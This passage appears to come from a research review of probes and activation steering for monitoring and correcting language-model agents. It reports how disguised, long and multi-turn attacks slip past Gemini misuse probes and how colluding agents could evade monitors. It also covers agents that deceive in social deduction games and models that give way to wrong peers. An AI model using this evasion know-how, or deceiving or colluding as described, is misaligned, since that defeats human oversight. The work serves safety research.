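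The jailbreak test used single questions. The evidence on long conversations comes from a handful of case studies, which give no harm rate to compare. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious, and Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama encouraged a user who was hinting at suicide. With capping, Qwen hedged and Llama recognised the signs of distress. However, the researchers replayed the original user messages word for word, so the simulated user never responded to what the capped model had said. A user or peer agent that wanted agreement might have pushed harder after a cautious reply.

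A model could also behave badly while staying near the assistant end of the axis. The invented sales agent can misreport its cost in a calm, professional tone, and its bounded business task is the kind of work that kept models near that end. Capping is therefore better suited to failures in which the model adopts another persona than to lies it tells while still in the assistant persona.

Stability over 15 turns of coding is also weak evidence about an agent that works on a program for hours. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift in long coding sessions, tests a remedy that doesn't require access to activations. A short exchange reminds the model that it is an AI assistant and demonstrates the required format. On four new formatting tasks, the exchange raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points. A placebo with the same structure but no mention of a persona worked just as well,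 so the identity reminder did not cause the improvement. An equivalent control for capping would apply the floor to activations along a random direction.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind tested probes on much longer inputs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The team trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their short examples had fewer than 10,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts around a million. Training on long inputs worked but cost 22 times as much, so the team looked for a probe that could learn from short inputs and still work on long ones. Of the 3,175 training examples for these probes, 41 were attacks spread over several turns and none was long.

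A simple linear probe that averages its scores across all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, because the harmless tokens in a long prompt outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose, for example, that a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +5 each, every other token scores −1, and the alarm goes off when the average is above 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +2, and the probe catches the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as without the request, and the probe misses it.

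Taking the highest score instead of the average removes this dilution but causes false alarms, because among a million harmless tokens a few will score high by chance. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of long harmless inputs.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected lies between the two. It slides a window of ten tokens along the input, takes a weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest result:

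score = max over t of (Σ αⱼsⱼ ÷ Σ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

where sⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is the weight that the probe has learned to give it. (The probe does this with ten sets of scores and weights.) A short harmful passage can still dominate its own window, and one odd token is less likely to set off the alarm.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
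|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weights over the whole input) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Highest-token probe | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
| Sliding-window probe (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
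| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the input | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The sliding window largely solved the length problem. The attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks and raised no false alarms. This pattern would result if long inputs lowered every score while the threshold stayed fixed.

The selected probe missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become malicious over several turns. This was three times its miss rate on short attacks, perhaps because no ten-token passage in a multi-turn attack looks very harmful. Another probe, which takes the peak of a running average, missed only 5.4% of multi-turn attacks but flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security.

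The probes did worst against an adversary. When Kramár and colleagues had another model rewrite short attacks to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge missed 20.7%. A more elaborate procedure, with repeated attempts and feedback, did not find significantly better disguises. The team says its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. If the probe handles the clear cases and passes about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error is somewhat lower than for either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide.

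Google has deployed misuse probes informed by this work in the public version of Gemini, so at least one fix of this kind is in live use. The error rates above come from test sets, some built from anonymised user traffic, not from the deployed probes. The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. At that rate, a million harmless requests would trigger 7,000 false alarms.

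It is unclear how far better probe design can make up for missing training data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes that describe each activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples. When moved from one collection of mathematics problems to another on the same model, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.753, against 0.630 for standard probes. On harmful content they did no better than standard probes, averaging 0.779 against 0.783.

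### One partner and no peers

Both main studies give the model a single conversation partner. In the capping study, that partner played a human who wanted help or company and had no reason to defeat the cap. In a group, several agents may write between the model's replies. If the model's position on the axis mostly follows the latest message, whichever peer writes last has considerable influence over that position.

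Peers that run the same model could make this worse. A drifting agent's messages can pull its copy away from the assistant persona, and the copy's replies can then make the first agent drift further. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also cites work in which instructions to debate made personas less stable among several agents. A cap might break this loop, since a capped agent would send back more assistant-like messages. But it limits drift along only one direction. In Qwen and Llama, the second most important dimension of the role vectors runs from collective characters, such as "swarm" and "hive", to individual ones. Lu and colleagues did not examine whether agents move along this dimension when they work in groups.

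Neither study gave the model a private channel to other agents. A probe could still monitor messages sent over such a channel, since they pass through the agent's activations, but peers could use it to agree on harmless-looking wording or divide a plan into parts that each score low. The Gemini probes already performed poorly when one user spread an attack over several turns. Those probes also monitor only the input, so they could miss an agent that receives an innocent message and then decides to collude, because the harm would be in its output. Kramár and colleagues leave output monitoring to future work.

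Researchers could test much of this with existing tools and little effort. They could repeat the 15-turn conversations with copies of the target model as partners, capping none, one or all of the copies and letting every agent respond freely to what the others write.

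## Correct answers under pressure from wrong peers

Kumarappan and Mujoo tested one agent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against three peers that all make the same mistake. They used 400 multiple-choice questions about history, government and philosophy that Llama answers correctly and confidently on its own. To produce the peers' messages, they told three other small models, from Google, Alibaba and Mistral, that a particular wrong answer was right and asked each for a short, convincing explanation. Llama then read the question, the three explanations and a closing line saying that all three models agreed.

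The main measure is yield, the share of correct answers that flip to wrong ones under pressure. Kumarappan and Mujoo infer flips from activations instead of counting written answers. They end each prompt with the words "The correct answer is (", record the activation at layer 25, and count a flip if the activation is closer to the average for the wrong answer than to the average for the right one. The exact yield depends on this procedure. With four wrong peers, it was 80.25%, compared with 68% when the researchers left out the added words and refitted the averages, and 49.25% when they refitted them on five times as many questions. Differences between conditions are therefore more reliable than single percentages. The effect itself is clear, because three wrong peers also cut the probability of the right answer by 76 percentage points.

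### The channel and the number of wrong peers

A chat model reads its context as a series of labelled turns. A peer's message can appear in the user's turn, as tool output, or in turns that the model reads as its own earlier replies. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested all three channels, and repeated the test with deliberately weak explanations from the peer models.

| How the wrong answer arrives | Yield, convincing explanations | Yield, weak explanations |
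|---|---|---|
| One insistent user, no peers | 44.00% | not applicable |
| Three named models, in the user's turn | 75.75% | 30.25% |
| Three anonymous sources, in the user's turn | 81.00% | 45.50% |
| The model's own earlier turns | 97.75% | 93.00% |
| Tool output | 98.00% | 99.75% |

The quality of the argument made a large difference in the user's turn but almost none in the model's own turns or in tool output. The figures for convincing explanations are probably too low, because about one in five of those explanations accidentally argued for the right answer. With those questions excluded, yield was 85.23% for named peers and 100% for the other two channels. An agent that calls another agent as a tool would receive the reply as tool output, one of the two most persuasive channels.

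The number of wrong peers needed to sway the model also depends on the channel. With four peers in the user's turn, yield stayed below 13% as long as at least one was right, and jumped to 80.25% when all four were wrong. With four peers in the model's own turns, yield reached 60.25% when only three were wrong. The pattern held with five and six peers.

Much of the pressure came from the closing line. Adding it to the anonymous explanations raised the yield from 35.75% to 81%, so a hostile peer could do a lot of damage with one well-chosen sentence. A bare statement of the wrong answer, with no peers, produced a yield of 64%. Llama also yielded more often when the claimed agreement matched the number of explanations it was shown. After three explanations, the yield was 82.25% with "3 out of 3 sources" and 64.75% with "100 out of 100 sources".

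### Where the right answer disappears

Kumarappan and Mujoo used activation patching to find where the model's answer flips. Suppose Llama is asked what gives an action moral worth according to Kant. Alone, it picks B, acting from duty, but it switches to D, producing good consequences, when its peers all argue for D. The researchers copy the activation at one layer from the run without peers into the run with them, then measure how much the probability of B recovers.

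Across the 400 questions, patching at layers 10 to 12 had no effect. It raised the probability of the right answer by 29 points at layer 14 and by 67 points at layer 16, and from layer 18 onwards it recovered 96.8% of the lost probability. The high figure is not surprising, since a clean activation from a late layer already contains the answer B. The layers where recovery begins and levels off are more informative. A clean activation inserted at layer 12 does not help because the next few layers draw on the peers' messages again and corrupt it, a process that is complete by layer 18.

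The researchers then patched the attention step and the MLP separately. At layer 14, clean attention output alone restored 23 points, while clean MLP output restored nothing. Layer 17 showed the same pattern. This makes sense because the peers' messages reach the answer through attention. Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, lost its correct answers in the same layers, and so did Llama on science questions.

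In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined individual attention heads in the same Llama model. They had one user state a wrong answer and kept only the questions on which the model gave in. The user's opinion began to affect the activation at the final token around layer 12, and the model retrieved its answer from layer 17 onwards. Patching four early heads reduced how often the model gave in from 100% to 13.5%.

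Switching a head off is cruder than patching it but doesn't require a clean run. Switching off just one of these early heads raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44% and lowered accuracy without pressure by at most 6%. The same heads mattered when the user described the wrong answer in other words, and when the model answered in free text instead of choosing a letter. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", most of the heads responsible were different, with only 4 of the top 10 in common. A fix built on the first set might therefore fail against a peer that expresses doubt without proposing an answer.

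### Two edits that need no clean copy

Kumarappan and Mujoo also tested two edits that could run live. The first used a sparse autoencoder at layer 19 and clamped each of the 100 features that pressure had changed most to its average value on questions without peers. This lowered the probability of the peers' answer by 21.9 points but raised that of the right answer by only 3.5. The second subtracted a difference-of-means direction at layer 25, which lowered the probability of the peers' answer by 32.5 points and raised that of the right answer by 10.5.

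Most of the freed probability went to the other two wrong answers. In the Kant example, Llama becomes less likely to say D, but more of that probability moves to A and C than to B, the right answer. An operator who measured only agreement with the wrong peers would call this a success. The right answer gained 10.5 points, which is small compared with the 76 points it lost under pressure on the full question set.

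Their position in the model may explain part of this, since layers 19 and 25 both come after the damage is complete. The clamped values are also averages over many questions, so they contain nothing that would favor B on this question. The heads Chen and colleagues studied act earlier, before the model has retrieved an answer, and blocking them did bring back right answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo's weak results are therefore stronger evidence against late, generic edits than against internal edits in general.

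These results are not evidence that the edits work across framings. The clamping test used 50 questions with named peers in the user's turn, and Kumarappan and Mujoo give one overall figure for the subtraction. An edit fitted to named peers might fail when the same text arrives as tool output. There is some reason to hope that clamping would carry over, because the features that weakened under pressure did so in all the strong framings, while many of those that strengthened were specific to one channel. Restoring only the weakened features cut the peers' answer by 15.6 points, while holding down only the strengthened ones cut it by 2.3.

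*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a subtraction like Kumarappan and Mujoo's in an earlier Llama model. The subtracted direction was built from agreeing and disagreeing replies, and the paper reports that the subtraction's effect was not specific to sycophancy. A fix like that could make an agent more stubborn instead of more accurate.

Monitoring did somewhat better than editing. A linear probe trained on four framings together predicted whether Llama would give in with an AUROC of 0.925 at layer 13, before the damage begins. A probe trained on named peers alone reached 0.821. But Llama gives in at very different rates across the four framings, so part of the task is recognising the channel. A detector that distinguished only the user's turn from the other two channels would score about 0.73 on this mixture. Testing the probe on a framing left out of its training data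 would be more informative.

### Suppressed reasoning or a promoted wrong answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure works mainly by suppressing features for sound reasoning. They argue that restoring these features accounts for most of the recovery in correct answers, and that removing the pull of the wrong answer doesn't bring the right one back. If they are correct, a fix has to restore the suppressed features. If pressure instead mainly promotes the wrong answer, blocking that signal might be enough.

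The evidence for suppression is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The features in question respond to ordinary text about philosophy, history and government, so they may track the subject more than the reasoning. Some also respond to particular answer letters. Kumarappan and Mujoo's probe results also count against suppression. A probe trained on clean activations to read the right letter was correct in 18.75% of cases under named peers and 1.5% when the text appeared as the model's own turns. If the right answer had simply faded, the probe's accuracy should have drifted towards the 25% expected from guessing, not far below it.

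Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured both effects directly in reasoning tasks where a tool or another source proposes an answer. They found that promotion of the proposed answer was nine times larger than suppression of the correct one. Chen and colleagues found both effects too. When the user named an answer, the early heads carried a pointer to that answer, and when the user only expressed doubt, other heads suppressed the original one. The peers in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment always named an answer, so promotion seems the better explanation for most of the flips, although their tests do not rule out some suppression.

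A model that gives in to wrong peers may still have the knowledge it needs to recover. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The model gave in to three wrong peers on 90% of the questions it had first answered correctly. They then looked for the middle step, Spain in this example, in the model's activations when it had given in. It ranked among the 100 most strongly represented words only 3 percentage points more often than an unrelated country. When they hid the model's own earlier answer from it, the difference was 25 points, even though the model still gave the peers' answer.

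The premise can survive, but using it did not reliably repair the answer. Adding the direction for "Spain" restored the original answer in up to 41% and 19% of cases in two Qwen models, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated place. It never did so in Llama. Ni and Zou steered along one direction at one layer, and did not try this with Llama's earlier answer hidden, so a better edit might still succeed. Similarly, Kawada and Kellis could read a direction in a Llama model for whether it had verified the proposed answer, but steering along it left the decision effectively unchanged.

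### Whether alignment training is to blame

Researchers often attribute sycophancy to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. To test this, Kumarappan and Mujoo compared the chat versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen with their base models, which have learned only to predict text. On questions that both versions could answer, the base model gave in to wrong peers at least as often as the chat model in 10 of 12 comparisons. The two exceptions were both in Mistral, whose base model still gave in 58% and 96% of the time. Base Llama gave in to named peers 75.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as the chat version. Chat training seems to have helped Qwen. When the peers' text appeared as the model's own turns, the base model gave in 92.0% of the time and the chat model 37.9%.

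These results are good evidence that the weakness does not originate in alignment training, but they don't show that such training has no effect on it. Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten most important opinion heads in Llama's chat model were already among the top ten in the base model, but the average effect of the chat model's ten strongest had more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116. The heads that retrieve answers had hardly changed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* offers a formal explanation. Preference training strengthens agreement if, among the answers the base model would give, those that endorse the user's belief earn a higher reward on average. The same training can also make a model more confident in what it knows, which might be why models don't yield more even though the opinion heads have a larger effect.

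Base models are also an imperfect comparison, because recent training text includes many chatbot conversations, from which a base model may have picked up habits that RLHF first produced in other models. Either way, a developer who adjusts only the preference training should not expect the problem to disappear. But the damage begins within about two layers of the same place in the base and chat models, so developers may not have to search for an internal fix from scratch after each round of training.

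### One correct dissenter

The most effective remedy did not modify the model. Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced one of the three wrong peers with a peer that argued for the right answer. This worked better than any of the five system prompts they tested, the best of which told Llama to be skeptical of claims about what other models had said and to verify them.

| Fix | Type of pressure | Yield without the fix | Yield with the fix | Drop in points |
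|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dissenter | Named peers, user's turn | 75.75% | 5.25% | 70.5 |
| Correct dissenter | Model's own earlier turns | 97.75% | 24.50% | 73.25 |
| Correct dissenter | Tool output | 97.75% | 44.25% | 53.5 |
| Skeptical prompt | Named peers, user's turn | 75.75% | 10.75% | 65 |
| Skeptical prompt | Anonymous sources, "3 out of 3" | 82.25% | 36.75% | 45.5 |
| Skeptical prompt | Bare assertion after the explanations | 69.75% | 41.75% | 28 |
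| Skeptical prompt | Bare assertion, no peers | 64.00% | 50.25% | 13.75 |

Against the attack the prompt was written for, it worked nearly as well as the dissenter, but against a bare assertion it kept between a fifth and two fifths of its effect. The dissenter kept about three quarters of its effect in its worst case, tool output, though the yield there was still 44.25%. However, the tests differed, since the prompt was tried on new wordings within the user's turn and the dissenter on new channels.

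A dissenter who gave no reasons provided 80% to 90% of the benefit, so Llama responded mainly to somebody endorsing the right answer. Rewriting the wrong explanations in the style of the right one made no significant difference, but outnumbering the dissenter did. With three wrong peers against one right one, yield was still only 12.75% to 20.75% in the user's turn, depending on the set-up, but it was 60.25% in the model's own turns and 76.75% for tool output. One honest agent therefore protects Llama well in a group of three, but much less in a larger group whose answers arrive in the model's own turns or as tool output.

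Activation patching suggests that a dissenting peer affects the same layers as pressure from wrong peers. On 50 questions, Kumarappan and Mujoo copied activations from runs with a dissenter into runs without one. At layers 14 to 18, this restored 73% as much of the right answer's probability as copying activations from runs with no peers. An edit at these layers could in principle imitate a dissenter, although the two edits they tested act on later layers.

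Other models do not always respond this way. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), reducing a majority from six agents to five raised Qwen2-72B's conformity rate from 30.0% to 39.9%. But *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a devil's advocate reduced conformity even when its answer was wrong. This matters because an operator usually doesn't know which answer is right and so cannot arrange for a correct dissenter. The operator could have one agent answer before it sees the others' messages. This would help when the agent knows the answer, but not when all the agents share a blind spot.

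### Small models and fixed answers

The models in these experiments are small, and it is unclear how far the results apply to larger ones. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports a conformity rate of only 10.4% among the six of its twelve models that solved the tasks most reliably, and finds that each model conforms most on the hardest tasks. But Llama conformed even on questions it otherwise answered reliably. Models of similar size also differed, with named peers flipping 8.3% of Qwen-2.5-7B's answers and 87.2% of Mistral-7B's. Size alone does not prevent conformity, since Llama3-70B conformed in 69.9% of cases in one test in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*.

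Kumarappan and Mujoo picked the wrong answers at random, and two more random draws gave similar yield rates for named peers, 78% and 79.5%. A hostile peer would choose its wrong answers more carefully. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) finds that conformity in the strongest models depends on which answer the group agrees on, and Kawada and Kellis find that a model accepts a wrong answer more readily if it already thought that answer likely. A peer running the same model could find such answers by looking at its own second choices.

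Llama also answered each question only once, whereas agents in a debate answer, read their peers' answers and answer again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that agents changed 1,923 of 5,200 answers when they reconsidered them without hearing from peers. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same, 960 then changed in a way that the study counts as strict conformity. Whether an agent sees its own first answer can also greatly affect how often it gives in. Ni and Zou's smallest Qwen model gave in on 8% of questions when its earlier answer was visible and 89% when it was hidden, while Llama gave in on 90% when it was visible and 71% when it was hidden. Changing how much of its own history an agent sees may therefore affect how often it gives in more than most fixes would.

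Questions with one right answer also test only informational conformity, in which an agent treats its peers' answers as evidence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes this from normative conformity, in which an agent agrees to fit in with the group. An agent on a hiring committee has no single right answer to give, and an edit that protects its factual knowledge might not stop it from agreeing to fit in.

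The peers in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment followed a script and never read Llama's reply. In a live group, an agent that gives in becomes one more wrong peer for the next agent. This is why experiments such as those in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) put agents steered against sycophancy back into larger groups.

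## Honesty steering in social deduction games

In a social deduction game, some players hold a secret role and usually have to mislead the others to win, so they gain from lying, unlike an agent that gives in to wrong peers. Researchers have tried to make the deceivers honest by changing their activations, with opposite results on the same model, Llama-3.3-70B. In one study, steering with a single honesty direction nearly stopped the deceivers from winning. In another, the model kept lying about its role after researchers adjusted more than a hundred features related to deception.

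### An honesty vector from outside the game

The game in the successful study was a text version of *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates, who win by completing tasks around a map or by identifying the impostors (*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). The impostors try to eliminate crewmates and avoid detection. Players act privately, then meet to discuss suspicions and vote on whom to eject. For their paper *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built the test environment so that deception would follow from the game's objectives. The prompts give the rules and each player's goal but contain no instruction to lie.

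In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues steered the impostors with a vector built from 50 non-game scenarios that they wrote. In each scenario, the model has a job and has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions of a scenario differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect, and leaving out the mistake counts as dishonesty.

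The model wrote its own reply to each version. The researchers averaged the activations over each reply, trained a logistic regression to tell honest replies from dishonest ones, and took its weights as the direction. On Llama, this direction was close to the difference of means. The regression also gives a boundary, m, that puts any token's activation on the honest or the dishonest side.

They compared three ways of using the direction. Let v be the direction scaled to length 1 and ρ = h·v a token's position along it. Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC) pushes every token equally far:

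h′ = h + αΔv

where Δ is the distance between the average honest and the average dishonest reply. The other two methods leave a token alone unless ρ is below m. Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves such a token to a fixed target s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v, with s = μ + ασ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest replies' positions. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) reflects the token across the boundary, and overshoots if α is above 1:

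h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

The best settings on Llama were at layer 26 of 80, with α at 4 for SwFC, 36 for StTP and 4 for StMP. As an invented example, suppose the boundary is at 0, dishonest replies average −2, and honest replies average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Three tokens would then move as follows:

| Position before steering | After SwFC | After StTP | After StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (clearly dishonest side) | 15 | 11 | 7 |
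| −0.1 (just below the boundary) | 15.9 | 11 | 0.7 |
| 1 (honest side) | 17 | 1 | 1 |

StTP pushes a token hard even when it is just below the boundary, whereas StMP barely moves a token that close. The standard deviation is calculated from averages over whole replies, which probably vary much less than single tokens, so a target 36 standard deviations above the honest mean may be less extreme than it sounds.

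Herbster and colleagues first tested the methods on 112 new scenarios like those used to build the vector. A second language model scored the replies for honesty. Unsteered replies written under the instruction to deflect averaged 24 out of 100. Steering raised this average to 75 with SwFC, 77 with StTP and 62 with StMP, compared with 93 for replies written under the honest instruction.

In Among Us, steering both impostors but not the crewmates raised the crewmates' win rate from about 49% to about 95% with StTP and 80% with StMP. The vector came from conversations with one user about the model's own mistakes, yet it worked in a game with several players and different lies. It also worked without any instruction to deceive, which makes it less likely that the vector represents only that instruction.

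### Honest play or bad play

Impostors also lose when they play badly. Herbster and colleagues left SwFC out of the game for this reason, and argue that StTP and StMP restore honesty without measurably reducing the model's abilities. Their own benchmarks contradict this for StTP on Llama. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the unsteered model scored 82.2%. It scored 78.9% with StMP but only 65.8% with StTP, a larger loss than the roughly 13 points it lost with SwFC. This is probably because ordinary text often falls below the honesty boundary in this model, so StTP pushes many tokens that need no correction.

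The 80% win rate with StMP is therefore better evidence of honesty than the 95% with StTP, some of which may come from worse play. The evidence for StTP is stronger in a replication on Qwen3.6-27B, where it lowered the MMLU score by only about 0.6 points and steering the impostors again raised the crewmates' win rate well above the unsteered level.

However, an exam score is weak evidence of how well an agent chooses a victim or answers an accusation. Steering might also weaken the impostor's commitment to its role. In the tests on single replies, StTP reached an honesty score of 77 when the researchers steered every token, including those in the prompt, but only 42 when they steered just the reply. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model begins to write. An impostor's role is also in its prompt, so if the researchers steered the whole prompt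 in the game too, the impostors may have lost partly because they pursued their goal less.

Two controls would help separate these explanations. Researchers could steer the impostors along a random direction that lowers their exam scores as much as honesty steering does, or steer the crewmates towards honesty and check whether they still complete their tasks and vote sensibly.

They would also need to count the lies, because the win rate doesn't show what the impostors said. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a finding by Milkowski and Weninger that language models playing Among Us deceive mostly by equivocating and rarely by lying outright. An automatic lie detector could miss much of this equivocation. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, some from the same Among Us environment, to detect statements the model believes to be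 false, and excluded statements that are true but misleading.

The win rate can also exaggerate the change in honesty. Suppose an impostor must get through three meetings to win, and steering gives it a 50% chance of confessing at each. It gets through all three only 12.5% of the time, so halving its lies would remove seven eighths of its wins. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, StTP with the same vector raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to 81.2%. The share of answers that were not honest therefore fell by about 60%, while the impostors' wins fell by about 90%.

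### Labelled features in Secret Agenda

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing sparse autoencoders could detect or prevent this kind of lie. The study adapted the board game Secret Hitler and used a scripted transcript to start the model in round six. The model is secretly the Fascist Leader and will win immediately if the others elect it president. Two players demand to know its party. A rule forbids lying in speeches, but nobody enforces it, and the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning.

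All 38 models tested lied at least once. This is a weak test, since each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of its 10. The lies did not require political language, as all six models tested on a version about snails and slugs also lied at least once.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked for features that track the lying. A language model usually writes each autoencoder feature's label after reading passages in which the feature is active. The researchers searched the labels in GemmaScope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". While Gemma lied about its role, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive in most examples, and only a feature for secrecy was reliably active.

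For the steering test, the researchers used a tool from Goodfire, an interpretability company, which adjusts a feature from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (as strong as possible). They tried more than 100 features of Llama-3.3-70B in the snail version. Turning down a single deception feature never made the model admit it was a slug. The model lied when the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to either −1 or +1. The tool could change the model's output, since turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

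The few exceptions show how poorly the labels predicted a feature's effect. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie but left the text badly incoherent. Turning up the feature labeled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Turning up the one labeled "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

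DeLeeuw and colleagues support the steering result with examples rather than a rate of lying at each setting, so they could have missed modest effects. If a feature reduced lying from 100% to 80% of runs, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that all five of five runs contained a lie. Their evidence is enough to reject the idea that an operator can search for "deception", turn the matching feature down and get an honest agent, but it doesn't rule out that some combination of features would work.

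### Unlabelled activations in an insider-trading task

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with a different task and a different way of choosing features. They wrote 149 prompts in which a trading agent could act on inside information, and sorted the answers of a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model by whether it made the trade, found the trade without making it, or refused. Most answers were refusals. For each of about 65,000 features, they compared the average activations for trades and refusals. They also drew two-dimensional maps that place similar activations close together, and trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters with autoencoders for both an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

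This evidence is weaker than it looks because the result was not tested on new prompts, and comparing so many features on 149 examples will produce some large differences by chance. Even if no feature tracked the decision, about 650 of 65,000 would pass a significance test at the 1% level.

The separation may also have little to do with deception. The researchers sorted the answers by whether the agent traded on the tip, not by whether it concealed anything, and an agent can trade on a tip and openly say so. The most discriminating features in the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", so they could simply distinguish text about carrying out a trade from text about refusing one. The clusters in that model also suggest this, because the larger model wrote the answers. If the smaller model's activations separate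 them, at least some of the signal must be in the wording.

The smaller model's features had sensible labels, but the researchers found the relevant features by comparing activations instead of searching the labels. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector also came from comparing activations.

### Why one study succeeded

The difference between the two steering tests probably comes largely from how the researchers chose what to change in the model. Both tests used Llama-3.3-70B, so the choice of model can't explain it. A feature labelled "deception and betrayal" may respond to text about betrayal, just as the banana feature responds to text about bananas, but a model that falsely writes "I am a Snail" is not writing about deception. The honesty vector came instead from the model's activations while it was itself being honest or evasive.

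This would also explain why suppression had so little effect. Clamping a feature to zero changes nothing if the feature is already inactive while the model lies, as the labelled features mostly were in Gemma.

A test called AuditBench comes closer to a controlled comparison. It uses versions of Llama-3.3-70B trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it, and an investigator agent tries to discover the behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 42% to 44% of cases without steering, 35% to 39% with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool, and 83% to 91% with Herbster and colleagues' vector and methods. The target models were the same, so the gain came from the new vector, the new way of applying it, or both.

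A direction fitted to contrasting examples can still have a small effect. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) studied QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They recorded activations under pairs of contrasting prompts and took the direction along which the differences between paired activations varied most. Directions built from prompts with and without a threat to delete the model for telling the truth detected deception with 89% accuracy. Adding these directions to the model's activations raised its rate of lying from zero to 40% on prompts that allowed either honesty or lying.

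Making the model more honest was harder. In role-plays much like Herbster and colleagues' scenarios, QwQ played assistants with a guilty secret, such as a prison guard that smuggles contraband, and users asked awkward questions. Another model scored QwQ's deception from 0 to 1. Steering towards honesty lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.59, while telling QwQ to be honest lowered it to 0.53.

The examples used to build the vector may be the reason. Wang and colleagues contrasted an instruction to be honest with permission to choose, and the model deceived a good deal under both, with scores of 0.53 and 0.70. The contrast was much clearer in Herbster and colleagues' tests, where the honest and dishonest instructions produced honesty scores of 93 and 24. Wang and colleagues also measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model replied, so their vector may represent the instruction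 more than the reply.

The layer being steered may also matter. Herbster and colleagues tried every layer of Llama and found that honesty steering worked best around layer 26. Goodfire's published autoencoder for the same model reads layer 50. If the steering tool also worked at layer 50, it may have intervened after the model's claim was largely fixed, as the late edits did in the experiments on wrong peers.

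The games and measures also differ. Secret Agenda has one speech and one direct question, while an impostor in Among Us can lose a long game through a single slip. A small gain in honesty is therefore easier to see in Among Us. However, Herbster and colleagues report that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had found steering ineffective in the same Among Us environment.

Swapping the methods between the two games would help explain why their results differ. Researchers could apply the honesty vector to the speech in Secret Agenda and clamp labelled deception features in Among Us. If the vector still produced confessions and the labelled features still failed, the choice of direction would be the main cause of the difference. If the vector failed in Secret Agenda, the game or the measure would matter more than the comparison so far suggests. Researchers could also choose autoencoder features by their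 activations in the 50 honesty scenarios, to test whether the problem lies in the labels or in the features themselves.

### Partners, liars and opponents that adapt

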